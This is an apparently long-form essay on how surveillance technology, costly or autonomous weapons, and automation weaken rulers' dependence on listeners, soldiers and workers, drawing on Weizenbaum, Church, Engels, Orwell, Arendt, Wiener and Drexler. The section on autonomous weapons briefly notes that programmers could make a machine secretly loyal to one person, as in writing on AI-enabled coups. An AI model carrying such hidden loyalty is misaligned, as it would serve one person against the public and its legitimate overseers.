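Speech was harder to process than payments, because somebody had to listen to it. Imagine that 16 million people, roughly the population of East Germany, each make 10 minutes of telephone calls a day. That comes to 160 million minutes, or about 2.7 million hours. If each listener works eight hours a day and never takes a day off, the government needs some 333,000 of them. That is about four times the Stasi's regular staff, and one person in every 48. (Few East German homes actually had a telephone, which made the Stasi's job easier.)

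In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, asked why the US Defense Department was paying for research on speech recognition. He suggested that only the manpower required kept many governments from listening to more telephone calls. A machine could discard the dull conversations and give officials transcripts of the rest. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, made a similar point in 1986 about AI that understands speech.

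Weizenbaum's machine would not have to be very good to replace most human listeners. If the average call lasts five minutes, there are 32 million calls a day. If a program passed 1% of them to human listeners, the government would need about 3,300 listeners instead of 333,000.

Such a program would still waste most of the listeners' time. If 1,000 of the day's calls concern a plot and the program catches 900 of them, the listeners will hear roughly 355 harmless calls for each one about the plot. Plotters who know about the program can also speak in code or stay off the telephone. Weizenbaum's argument holds for surveillance meant to find a few targets cheaply or to frighten everybody, but is weaker for surveillance that has to catch every conspirator.

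Weizenbaum wrongly expected speech recognition to be so expensive that only governments and perhaps a few very large companies could afford it. In 2023 OpenAI charged 0.6 cents a minute for machine transcription. At that price, transcribing all 160 million minutes would cost $960,000 a day, or about $1,050 a year for each listener replaced. Small states and police departments can afford to transcribe calls on a scale that Weizenbaum thought only great powers could manage.

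### Church's warning

In 1975 Frank Church, a Democratic senator from Idaho, led the first Senate inquiry into abuses by the US intelligence agencies. It was prompted by a newspaper report that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had illegally spied on opponents of the Vietnam War. Welna's *Latest Domestic Surveillance Issues Conjure Up Church Committee's Probe* recounts a hearing at which a former CIA official, James Angleton, agreed that the agency should have told the president about one domestic programme but had not. When Senator Walter Mondale asked him why the CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation had opened the mail of Martin Luther King, the novelist John Steinbeck and Mondale himself, Angleton asked to answer in private.

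The committee also investigated the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *No Place to Hide*, a 2006 Village Voice column, summarises the committee's findings. For three decades, in an operation called SHAMROCK, telegraph companies had given the agency copies of most telegrams sent from the United States to other countries. The agency also used a "watch list" of Americans and American organisations to sort the messages it intercepted. Congress had not known about the list.

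In SHAMROCK, computers began to loosen the limit that labour had placed on surveillance. At first the companies handed over paper copies of telegrams. In the 1960s they began to supply magnetic tape, so a computer could search the telegrams for names on the watch list. People still had to read what it selected. According to the committee's final report, analysts were reviewing about 150,000 messages a month by the early 1970s.

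Church warned in August 1975 that the government could at any time turn the equipment the agency aimed abroad on Americans, and that there would then be "no place to hide". In the best-known part of his warning, reproduced by the College of Wooster, he said that if a dictator ever took charge, this technology could allow the government to impose total tyranny, with "no way to fight back".

Church said that the surveillance capacity already existed, and that if a dictator took power, the technology would make that dictator very hard to remove. He did not say that the United States was a tyranny, or that surveillance would make it one. People have to organise to resist a government, and Church thought the government could now discover even their most careful and private attempts to do so.

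This last step is the weakest. The Okhrana often knew what revolutionaries were planning, and the Stasi knew a great deal about East German dissidents, yet neither saved its government. A dictator also needs people who will operate the equipment and make the arrests. Church could have answered that neither police force could monitor most communications, so their failures do not show what a dictator with the NSA's equipment could do. But his committee's figures suggest that in 1975 the agency could collect far more than it could read.

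Church imagined someone taking power and then finding the surveillance equipment, but a president could also use it to stay in power, for example by spying on rivals. The agencies had already opened the mail of Mondale, a senator who might compete for the presidency and who became vice-president in 1977. If surveillance helps leaders win the elections that are supposed to be able to remove them, it is a danger even before a dictator takes power.

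### Laws in place of inconvenience

American lawmakers had already begun to respond to databanks. In 1973 a committee advising the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), chaired by Willis Ware of RAND, proposed five rules for organisations that keep computerised records about people:

1. They must not keep any such records in secret.
2. People must be able to find out what is in their record and how the organisation uses it.
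3. People must be able to stop an organisation from using information collected for one purpose for another purpose without their consent.
4. People must be able to correct their records.
5. Organisations must ensure that the data are reliable enough for their purpose and take precautions against misuse.

The third rule deals directly with linked records. In the leaflet example, the ticket offices collected names to sell tickets, so the rule would bar them from giving the names to the police without the travellers' consent unless a law allowed it.

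The Privacy Act of 1974 applied versions of these rules to federal agencies. It also limited the records they could keep of how people use their rights to speech, assembly and religion. But the Act lets an agency share records for a "routine use" that is compatible with the original purpose, and agencies have interpreted this phrase broadly. The CIA and law-enforcement agencies can exempt many of their files from parts of the Act. The Act also does not cover most private companies, which mattered little while the government held the largest databanks.

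In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which grew out of the Church Committee's work. It required the government to get a warrant from a special court that meets in secret before intercepting Americans' communications inside the country for intelligence purposes. The law was meant to keep the NSA's surveillance directed abroad, even if a president wanted to use it at home.

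After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants. *The New York Times* revealed this in December 2005. Congress punished no one, and in 2008 it legalised much of the programme and gave the telephone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits. Salon's *Surveillance State evils*, a 2012 opinion column, says that Congress gutted the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and that Senator Frank Church's 1975 warning about the agency had come true. The first charge is fairer than the second, because Church was warning about a dictatorship, and Americans voted the governing party out in 2008.

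FISA was also narrower than it looked, because a list of whom people call can be as useful as what they say. From 1992 the Drug Enforcement Administration used subpoenas, which required no judge's approval, to collect records of Americans' calls to many foreign countries. The public did not learn the programme's scale until 2015.

### What the 2013 disclosures showed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most phone calls in the United States. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of the calls, but not their contents. The FISA court had approved the collection in secret since 2006. It accepted that nearly everyone's records could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations because the agency might later need to search them.

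These records came close to the map that Arendt had imagined. An analyst started with one suspicious phone number, found every number it had been in contact with, and repeated the step up to twice more. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, calculated in 2014 that if each number has 75 new contacts, the first step reaches 75 numbers, the second 5,625, and the third about 420,000. The Okhrana had needed agents, copyists and draughtsmen to connect Savinkov to fewer than a hundred people.

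Ball (2026), who had reported on Snowden's documents for *The Guardian*, argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the agency could collect much more than it could analyse. Ball recalls that the agency struggled to show Congress any successes. It could point to one case in which the system had helped to catch someone, over an $8,500 donation to the Somali militant group al-Shabab.

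The laws of the 1970s partly worked. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of telephone records, and in June Congress passed a law to end it. But neither the secret court nor the congressional committees that knew of the programme had stopped it. Most citizens could not object because they did not know about it, a situation that the HEW committee's first rule, against secret record systems, was supposed to prevent.

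### AI analysis and purchased data

By 2026 a government could buy much of the information that the 1970s laws had tried to keep it from collecting. Phone apps, shops and advertisers record where people go and what they buy, and data brokers sell the records. In 2018 the Supreme Court decided that police usually need a warrant to get records of a person's past movements from a telephone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that, in its view, the ruling did not apply to location data it bought. The Privacy Act restricts what agencies do with some records once they have them, but it does not stop agencies from buying data.

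Ball describes how federal agencies can use such purchases to identify the owner of an anonymous social media account. If the owner has used the account even once to log in to a delivery service, a purchased dataset may link it to a name and perhaps a home address. This is what Clarke called dataveillance, with companies supplying the files. Armer worried that businesses could not resist government pressure, but he did not foresee that many would sell the data willingly.

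AI programs can now do much of the reading as well. They can transcribe, translate and summarise conversations, and compare them with other records. Ball imagines the FBI creating hundreds of AI-run accounts that spend months posting like ordinary residents and then join the private chat groups in which people organise protests. Encryption would not stop these accounts, because it hides messages only from people outside the group. The accounts would also do the work of the Okhrana's informers, who needed wages and could have second thoughts. The case is hypothetical, but Ball argues from interviews with police, former intelligence officers and people in the technology industry that all the necessary technology exists.

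In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems already in use, including number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They found that governments in both democracies and autocracies were merging administrative records and using them for policing or political punishment. They also found that rules requiring a human check did little when users ignored them.

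Sania and colleagues chose well-documented systems that already seemed relevant to their question, so we cannot tell from their study how common these problems are. But the study does count against the hope that scattered systems protect people because no single organisation sees everything. When several agencies and companies each run part of a system, each can say another is responsible, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account.

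Automation may also make secret surveillance harder to expose. Leaks to newspapers led to the Church Committee and revealed Bush's programme, and Snowden had seen the NSA's files through his job. A government that needed 3,300 listeners instead of 333,000 would have to trust far fewer people to keep quiet, and could choose them more carefully.

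## Weapons, soldiers and the people who can refuse orders

A government can use surveillance to identify its opponents, but it still needs people to arrest them and may need soldiers to put down a revolt. Technology might help rulers do this if new weapons cost so much that ordinary people cannot fight an army that has them, or if machines replace soldiers, who can refuse to fire.

A tank gives a government some protection against both rebels and disobedient soldiers. Rebels cannot build one, and its crew of four can do the work of many infantrymen, so the government depends on fewer people who could refuse orders. But costly weapons do not save a government if its soldiers change sides. Replacing those soldiers with obedient machines does not protect it either if rebels can cheaply buy machines of their own.

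### The end of the barricade

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, fought in the German risings of 1849. In his 1895 *Introduction to Karl Marx's The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850*, he explained why the street fighting that had decided revolutions up to 1848 would rarely work again.

In 1848 soldiers carried smooth-bore muzzle-loaders. By 1895 they had magazine rifles that, by Engels's reckoning, shot four times as far, ten times as fast and ten times as accurately. One shell could demolish the best barricade. Railways could more than double a city's garrison in 24 hours, and the long, straight streets of the new districts gave the army a clear field of fire. Rebels in 1848 had made their own ammunition from powder and lead, but by 1895 each type of gun needed its own factory-made cartridge, and most guns were useless without it.

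Engels thought that when barricades beat armies, they did so by making soldiers hesitate rather than by firepower. In Paris in July 1830 and February 1848, a civic guard stood between the rebels and the troops. It joined the rebels or wavered, and the troops wavered too. In June 1848 the guard opposed the rising from the start, and the rising failed. On this account, better artillery hurt rebels mainly by destroying barricades before soldiers had time to develop doubts.

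Engels advised socialists to rely on elections for the time being. The German Social Democrats had grown from 102,000 votes in 1871 to 1,427,000 in 1890, and he thought that all the magazine rifles of Europe and America could not shoot a party of millions out of existence. He also pointed out that whole legions of the Roman army had been Christian when Diocletian tried to suppress Christianity. The Russian and German governments later had all the weapons on Engels's list but could not rely on their forces to obey. In 1917 the garrison of Petrograd joined the crowds it was supposed to disperse, and the tsar fell. In 1918 German sailors refused to put to sea, and within two weeks the emperor had lost his throne.

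The English novelist Aldous Huxley (1947) argued in *Science, Liberty and Peace*, first published in America in 1946, that the tank, the flame-thrower and the bomber had "made nonsense of the old techniques of popular revolt". In 1848, he wrote, a sporting gun was a match for a soldier's musket. He also thought people had owed much of their liberty to inefficient government, because past tyrants had been willing to oppress them but had lacked the equipment and organisation.

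Huxley concluded that people must resist where better weapons give no advantage. In a democracy they can vote, strike and campaign. Where there is no democracy, he recommended satyagraha, the disciplined non-violent resistance that Mohandas Gandhi had organised in South Africa and India. He noted that Germans in the Ruhr had tried something similar against French occupation in 1923, though without preparation, and that it had broken down. He accepted that satyagraha might fail against a ruthless enemy, but thought the resisters would then be no worse off materially than if they had submitted or lost a battle. That is doubtful, since a government may kill peaceful resisters and spare those who submit.

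### Orwell's rule about weapons

Two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that an age will tend to be despotic when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" as long as nobody can counter it.

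Orwell thought that if atomic bombs had been as easy to make as bicycles, they might have ended either the centralised police state or civilisation. But only three or four countries could afford them, so he expected two or three super-states, each ruled by a self-appointed oligarchy, that would never use the bomb on one another. He expected their subjects to lose all power to revolt, and thought the world might become as "horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

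Orwell's best example is the musket, which he credited with making the American and French revolutions possible. Americans could make muskets, but much of their gunpowder came from France, and a French fleet of expensive warships trapped the British army at Yorktown. In Paris in 1789, mutinous soldiers brought cannon to the attack on the Bastille. A cheap weapon helps rebels only if they are also organised, and monarchs could buy muskets too. Frederick the Great armed his Prussian troops with them, and so did Catherine the Great in Russia, where her army crushed an enormous peasant revolt in the 1770s.

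Rifles fit the rule better. Orwell pointed to Boers, Moroccans and Abyssinians who had used them to fight for independence, sometimes successfully. Ethiopia (Abyssinia) defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 using large numbers of imported rifles. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas and won within a year. But these people were fighting foreign armies, and a rule that holds for conquest may not hold for revolts against a country's own rulers.

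Tanks and bombers are evidence against the rule when governments use them at home, because soldiers can decide which side these expensive weapons help. In 1974 junior officers in Portugal used armoured vehicles to overthrow a dictatorship that had lasted more than forty years. The Shah of Iran had one of the best-equipped armies in the world, with hundreds of modern tanks, and lost power in February 1979 when his generals declared themselves neutral.

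Orwell was right that nuclear powers would avoid large wars with one another, and he called their hostile peace a "cold war" before most people had heard the phrase. But he was wrong that the bomb would end revolt, because no ruler can use it on a crowd in the capital. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991. South Africa's white minority government secretly built six atomic bombs, dismantled them, and lost power in the election of 1994. Orwell's rule is therefore more useful for judging which states can conquer others than which governments can survive opposition at home.

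### Mass armies and equality

Weapons also affect how many soldiers a ruler needs. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski built a theory on this in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) quotes his claim that military organisation shapes society mainly "by determining the distribution of naked power".

Andreski's central measure was the military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves in its armed forces. A country of 20 million people with 200,000 under arms has a ratio of 1%. He argued that rulers who need most men to fight have to share more wealth and privilege with them. If a few men with costly equipment can do all the fighting, they can keep more for themselves.

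Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert (2011), in *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies*, note that in Andreski's historical cases, the ratio tended to fall and warriors' economic advantage tended to grow when weapons and training became more expensive. But their model produces the same pattern without any bargaining. In the model, warriors and peasants each have as many children as their incomes allow, and warriors' children cost more because they need arms and training. If that cost rises, warriors have fewer children, and their numbers fall until each warrior is richer. Peasants' incomes do not change. So Andreski's cases do not establish that warriors' advantage grew because rulers stopped needing peasants as soldiers.

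Figures are better for more recent centuries. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compiles army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, using 443 observations, each of one country in one year of war. The average wartime force grew from about 95,000 in the seventeenth century to 180,000 in the eighteenth, 482,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. Populations grew too, so the share of people under arms stayed between 1.6% and 1.8% from the seventeenth century through the nineteenth, then doubled to 3.4% in the twentieth.

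Onorato and his co-authors attribute the change mainly to railways. An army that marched had to feed itself from the land it crossed, and a million men in one place would soon have starved. After 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a war, the share of the population in the military was about two percentage points higher on average. It fell by roughly as much after 1970, around the time cruise missiles let governments strike accurately from a distance. The French Revolution, which many historians treat as the start of the mass army, had no detectable effect across the thirteen powers. The published version, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), reaches the same conclusions.

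The evidence on railways is stronger than the evidence on missiles. Countries with more track mobilised more of their people, and the expectation of war does not seem to have led governments to build much extra track. Missiles are harder to assess because great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and other things also changed around then, including attitudes to conscription.

These findings complicate Engels's argument. The railways that carried troops quickly to rebellious cities also made governments dependent on millions of conscripts, many of them workers. Onorato and colleagues point out that other research has linked the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes and a sharp fall in the income share of the rich, and that several countries introduced universal suffrage around the First World War.

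But conscripts often had no say in government. Prussia adopted universal conscription in 1813, Austria in 1868 and Russia in 1874, and none of them was a democracy. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union both raised enormous armies. Since 1970 armies have shrunk and many dictatorships have become democracies, which is the opposite of what one would expect if mass armies held rulers to account. Andreski's link is more plausible for the division of wealth than for accountability, and he was himself pessimistic about accountability. As Liberty and Power recounts, he thought that organised armies were gaining such an advantage over unarmed populations that one state could fairly easily control the world by force, and that even the United States would probably not stay liberal if it did so.

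### Arendt on power and violence

Theorists had been saying since about 1900 that better government weapons made revolution less likely. In the essay *Reflections on Violence*, later expanded into the book *On Violence* (1970), Arendt (1969) replied that the revolutions since then did not support this claim. She argued that governments had always been so much better armed than the public that improvements made "hardly any difference". In her view, a government wins every contest of violence as long as its soldiers obey, but its weapons are useless to it once they stop. In Hungary in 1956, the government's weapons passed to the rebels within hours.

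Arendt's argument depends on a distinction between power and violence. Power, as she uses the word, is what people have when they act together, and it lasts only as long as enough of them keep supporting the group. Violence is the use of implements to hurt or coerce, and "up to a point" it can work without many people behind it. A robber with a gun, for example, needs no supporters to make a bank clerk obey instantly.

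That point comes early for a government, because one person cannot aim every gun. Even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers. Slaves outnumbered their owners, who relied more on solidarity with one another than on superior weapons. During the unrest of May 1968, President Charles de Gaulle went to see his generals in person and, by Arendt's account, won their support with concessions. She wrote that he would not have needed to leave Paris if he could simply have given them orders.

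Arendt thought violence could destroy power, as Soviet tanks had just done in Czechoslovakia, and she expected that Gandhi's methods would have led to a massacre if used against Stalin or Hitler. This is a serious objection to Huxley's advice. But she also thought that violence cannot create power, and that rulers who depend on it lose the support they had. A government that rules by terror eventually turns on its own officials, because it fears anyone who can act with others. She suspected that Stalin's successors relaxed the terror because they saw it would paralyse the country.

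Her account is hard to test. If a government falls, she can say it had already lost its power, and if it survives, she can say enough people still supported it. She admitted that a collapse of support often becomes visible only in a confrontation. To predict the outcome, one would have to measure soldiers' willingness to obey before they receive the order.

Arendt allowed one exception, robot soldiers. She thought they would remove "the human factor completely" and might let one man destroy anyone he pleased by pushing a button. She quoted a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". The forecast was wrong by decades at least, but her claim was about what such machines would change if they came.

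### How many people have to obey

A simple calculation shows why the number of people involved might matter. Suppose that a president orders the army to arrest the members of parliament, and that the plan fails unless all 50 commanders comply. Each has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8%. If machines do most of the work and only three commanders have to comply, the chance rises to about 86%, even though each commander is as likely to refuse as before.

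The result depends heavily on assuming that one refusal is enough to stop the plan. If the president needs only 45 of the 50, the chance of getting them is 96%. Governments often have spare units. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army into Beijing against the protesters there. His superiors removed him, and in June the 38th Army attacked without him.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid a civil war within the army and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters hurry to seize the radio station because a coup succeeds with little fighting if they can convince every officer that the others have already accepted it. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev let the evening news show Boris Yeltsin defying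 them from the top of a tank, so viewers, including soldiers, could see that the outcome was still undecided.

The calculation is different if commanders coordinate. Suppose each commander does what they expect the others to do, and all of them expect obedience on 19 days out of 20 and refusal on the remaining day. Each commander still has a 5% chance of refusing, but the chance that all comply is now 95%, whether there are 50 of them or three, so the president would gain nothing by replacing 47 of the 50 with machines.

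Machines could still help a ruler in another way. They do not try to guess who will win, so a crowd or a broadcast cannot persuade them to defect. The ruler would keep some forces even if the human army changed sides all at once, but would then depend heavily on the people who control those forces. Like Hume's sultan, who had to keep the good opinion of his mamelukes, a ruler with three commanders has to keep the good opinion of three people, who could easily plot together.

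### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

In the autumn of 1989 East Germans began marching through Leipzig on Monday evenings to demand reform. The government had publicly approved of the killings in Beijing in June. Three days before the march of 9 October, a local newspaper printed a letter in which a militia commander promised to defend socialism, if necessary with weapons. Hospitals prepared for casualties. About 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen waited in the city.

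Some 70,000 people came, far more than the authorities had expected. Three local party secretaries had joined the conductor Kurt Masur and others in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city centre. Some militiamen had not reported for duty. Helmut Hackenberg, the district's acting party chief, telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership in Berlin, for a decision. Krenz said he would call back. As the crowd approached, Hackenberg told his forces to act only in self-defence. By the time Krenz rang back to approve, the marchers had gone past. Nine days later East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned, and a month after the march the Berlin Wall was open.

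The government had more than enough firepower to stop the unarmed marchers in Leipzig but did not use it, which supports Arendt against Huxley. But Leipzig is not a clear case of disobedience, because nobody ordered the soldiers to shoot. Officials at each level avoided responsibility for a massacre, partly because they were unsure that their men would carry it out. Doubt about whether soldiers will obey can therefore restrain a government even when no soldier refuses an order.

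Moscow also affected the outcome. Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising in East Germany in 1953, but in 1989 the several hundred thousand Soviet troops still stationed there stayed in their barracks.

If the 8,000 men had been machines, the party would not have had to worry about absent militiamen or whether the rest had relatives in the crowd. But Hackenberg or Krenz would still have had to decide to kill people in front of the whole city. Machines would have removed the soldiers' hesitation, but only some of the leaders' reasons to hesitate.

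### Guerrillas and cheap drones

Guerrilla wars are only limited evidence against the claim that costly weapons put armed resistance out of reach. Arendt cited Vietnam, where guerrillas held off the United States for years, at first largely with captured or stolen American weapons. She added that Spanish guerrillas had done much the same to Napoleon's army. But both groups had help from foreign states, and both were fighting foreigners who could go home. A ruler who would face prison or death after losing has much more reason to keep fighting.

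Syria is a better test. Bashar al-Assad's government responded to protests in 2011 with gunfire and later with air raids on its own cities. Roger Berkowitz observed in *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), written for the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, that Assad had kept control but had done lasting damage to his power. In late 2024 rebels advanced from the north-west, Assad's soldiers abandoned their posts, and Damascus fell in less than two weeks. Arendt's theory explains the end of the war well, but Assad's aircraft, with help from Russia and Iran, had kept him in office for more than a decade after much of the country turned against him.

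The Syrian rebels also had small attack drones. In Ukraine, drones that cost a few hundred dollars have destroyed tanks that cost millions. Orwell thought only a way of fighting that did not depend on huge factories could reverse the trend towards despotism. Drones that volunteers can assemble in a workshop may offer one.

Cheap drones clearly make it easier to hurt an army, but Myanmar gives some reason to doubt that they make a government easier to remove. After the army seized power in 2021, resistance groups used commercial drones to drop bombs on its bases. The army then bought drones and jamming equipment in larger numbers and regained ground, so the resistance's advantage lasted only until the army could counter it. Engels's point about cartridges applies too, because the motors, batteries and chips in a home-made drone come from large factories, most of them in China. A government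 that controls those factories, or the border, can cut off the supply.

### Autonomous weapons in 2026

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further orders from a person. By 2026 some of this autonomy had become common in war. In Ukraine, an operator often chooses a target and a drone's software completes the attack if jamming cuts the radio link. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only flying drones and ground robots, which people steered remotely.

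No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted at the United Nations for more talks on limiting them, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not forbid such weapons. No government has replaced its soldiers or riot police with them. A ruler facing a revolt needs forces that can search houses, guard prisoners and hold a city for months, and these tasks are harder for a machine than hitting a vehicle.

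Even a fully robotic army would need people to build, program and repair it. Berkowitz agrees but argues that these people can justify their work much more easily than a soldier can justify shooting a protester. A technician can believe that the machines are for defence, or that somebody else will decide how to use them. But technicians can also refuse before a crisis begins, and programmers can restrict which orders a machine will accept. Programmers could also make a machine secretly loyal to one person, a danger central to recent writing on AI-enabled coups.

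Soldiers can refuse in the street, where a crowd has a chance to win them over. Engels's soldiers wavered because the barricade held them up in front of people they had orders to kill, and the men in Leipzig could hear the marchers shouting to them. Engineers have to refuse in advance, and a crowd can't win them over if they finished their work two years earlier in another city.

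## Automation and the loss of workers' bargaining power

A government pays its soldiers and engineers out of wealth produced by other people, who can also refuse to work. When workers strike, their employer loses money at once and the government soon loses tax revenue. Even without a strike, rulers have reason to seek the support of people whose work they tax. If machines produced the wealth, workers would lose both kinds of leverage.

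Suppose a government spends $30 billion a year, raises all of it by taxing people's work, and has $3 billion in reserve. A general strike that stopped all work would empty the reserve in about five weeks. If machines produced nine-tenths of the taxable wealth and kept running during the strike, the reserve would last a year, much longer than most strikers' savings.

Machines can also weaken workers against their employer without strengthening the government. In January 1986 about 6,000 workers at Rupert Murdoch's British newspapers went on strike. Murdoch's company dismissed them and moved production to a plant at Wapping in east London, where computerised typesetting needed far fewer people. The papers kept appearing, and after a year the unions gave up. But the company still relied on members of another union to run the plant, on journalists to cross the picket line and on police to keep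 the gates open. The strikers could also still vote against a government that had sided with Murdoch.

### Wiener's mechanical slaves

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1949), in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, warned the head of the American car workers' union about "the factory without employees". In such a factory, a small, cheap computer would be connected to instruments that measured heat or light and to motors that moved the machinery. The computer would check the results of each movement and correct the next. Wiener guessed that these factories would cause a crisis within ten to twenty years, or mass unemployment within two if a war drew workers into the army.

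A large company had asked Wiener for advice on such controls, and he had refused. He expected others to have the same idea, so he offered to help the union build the machines and keep the profits for workers. If the union preferred to suppress the idea, he would help with that instead. Reuther replied that he was interested, but the union never went into the business of making them.

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and argued that anyone who competes with slaves has to accept the conditions of slaves. He expected these machines to replace simple judgement, where earlier ones had replaced muscle, and so to threaten clerks as well as factory hands. He thought corner shops and small garages were safer because their work was too varied and small in scale to justify the cost of automation. He predicted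 far worse unemployment than in the depression of the 1930s.

In an earlier statement, reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that the key word was competition, and that mechanical slaves might be very good for people who did not have to compete with them. This explains his offer to the union, since workers who owned the machines would receive the income from them.

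Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves was more about wages than about who governs, and he did not claim that factory owners would take over the state. Slaveholders needed their slaves and feared revolt, whereas machines can neither run away nor rebel. Mass unemployment did not come when Wiener expected. The American rate, which had reached about 25% in 1933, averaged below 7% in every year of the 1950s and 1960s. In a revised edition Wiener was already less pessimistic, because many of the managers he had met at two large conferences took the danger seriously. But in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he again described unemployment from automation as a serious problem that was "no longer conjectural".

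### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the car worker James Boggs sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The group, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), named three revolutions, in nuclear weapons, human rights and cybernation, its term for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. It was mainly concerned with cybernation. Most Americans could buy things only because they had jobs, and the committee thought machines were breaking this link between work and income.

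The committee reported that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, faster than before, while official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%. It estimated that over eight million people wanted work and had none, twice the official figure, which left out many who had stopped looking. By its count, private industry's own efforts had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962.

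It also reported that a durable machine might cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. If the worker earned $6,000 and the machine lasted ten years, it would cost $200 a year, apart from power, repairs and interest. Wiener compared competing with machines to competing with slaves, and in this example the worker would have to accept a thirtieth of the old wage to keep the job.

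The committee proposed that the government guarantee everyone an adequate income, whether or not they worked. It wanted unions to bargain for people who had lost their jobs as well as those who still had them, organise the unemployed, and gain a say in how their pension funds invested. It also wanted the government to use licences to control the speed of automation, and planning agencies under elected representatives to direct the economy.

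People on a guaranteed income would depend on the government instead of an employer, and they could not strike if the government later cut the income. The committee relied on democracy to prevent such cuts, and the example of pensioners partly supports its view. Pensioners can't strike either, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on pensions and are afraid to cut them. But pensioners have the support of workers who expect to grow old themselves, and governments still need those workers, so the pensioners' success does not show that votes would be enough if a government needed nobody's work.

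### Why work did not run out

The memorandum had itself set out the economists' objection that higher spending would create jobs. The economists were right about the 1960s. After a large tax cut and then heavy spending on the war in Vietnam, unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969. A presidential commission, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, concluded in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that the earlier unemployment was mostly due to weak demand and that technology eliminates jobs but not work. It still recommended a minimum income and public jobs for people who could not find other jobs.

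The longer record supports the commission. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000, but people found other work, much of it in new occupations. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that the census did not list in 1940.

This record is reassuring only if there will always be tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Farmhands who lost their jobs to tractors could still drive lorries, teach or keep accounts, but there was no other work for the horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that human labour might lose its importance in the same way.

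Economists argue that people can still find paid work when machines do everything better, but their wages then depend on how cheaply owners can add more machines. Suppose that in an hour a machine can do $100 worth of design or $10 worth of cleaning, and a person can do $5 worth of cleaning. While machines are scarce, their owner will use them for design and pay the person up to $5 an hour to clean. But if another machine costs 20 cents an hour to build and run, and cleans twice as fast as the person, nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents an hour. People may always be able to find something to do, but the wage could be too low to live on, and owners would have no reason to fear a strike by workers they could replace so cheaply.

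### Drexler and the state that could discard its people

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mostly about assemblers, hypothetical molecule-sized machines that would build objects by placing molecules exactly where the design required. Some assemblers could copy themselves, so adding more would cost almost nothing. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and had enough energy and materials, one would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. An owner would need few workers to build or run a factory.

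In chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", Drexler considers what governments might do with assemblers and advanced AI. He thought they would be more useful to an oppressive government than nuclear weapons, which can only destroy and so are of little use to a secret police force. Small machines and AI could infiltrate, seize and govern a territory.

Drexler then asked why states treat people as well as they do, and compared states with dogs. Dogs evolved largely to please people because people decided which dogs would breed. States evolved through growth, imitation and conquest. Pleasing people sometimes helped states survive, but they always had to be able to use people as leaders, police and soldiers. Nobody fully controls a state. Voters and heads of government both complain that they cannot direct the government, and even kings had to respect custom and the practical limits of power to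 remain kings.

Drexler argued that new technology could let states control their people more completely. Assemblers could fill homes and streets with tiny surveillance devices, and AI that understood speech could listen to everyone. Machines designed to repair cells could instead sedate whole populations or damage their brains. Some governments already spied on, tortured and drugged people, and Drexler saw such control as an extension of those practices.

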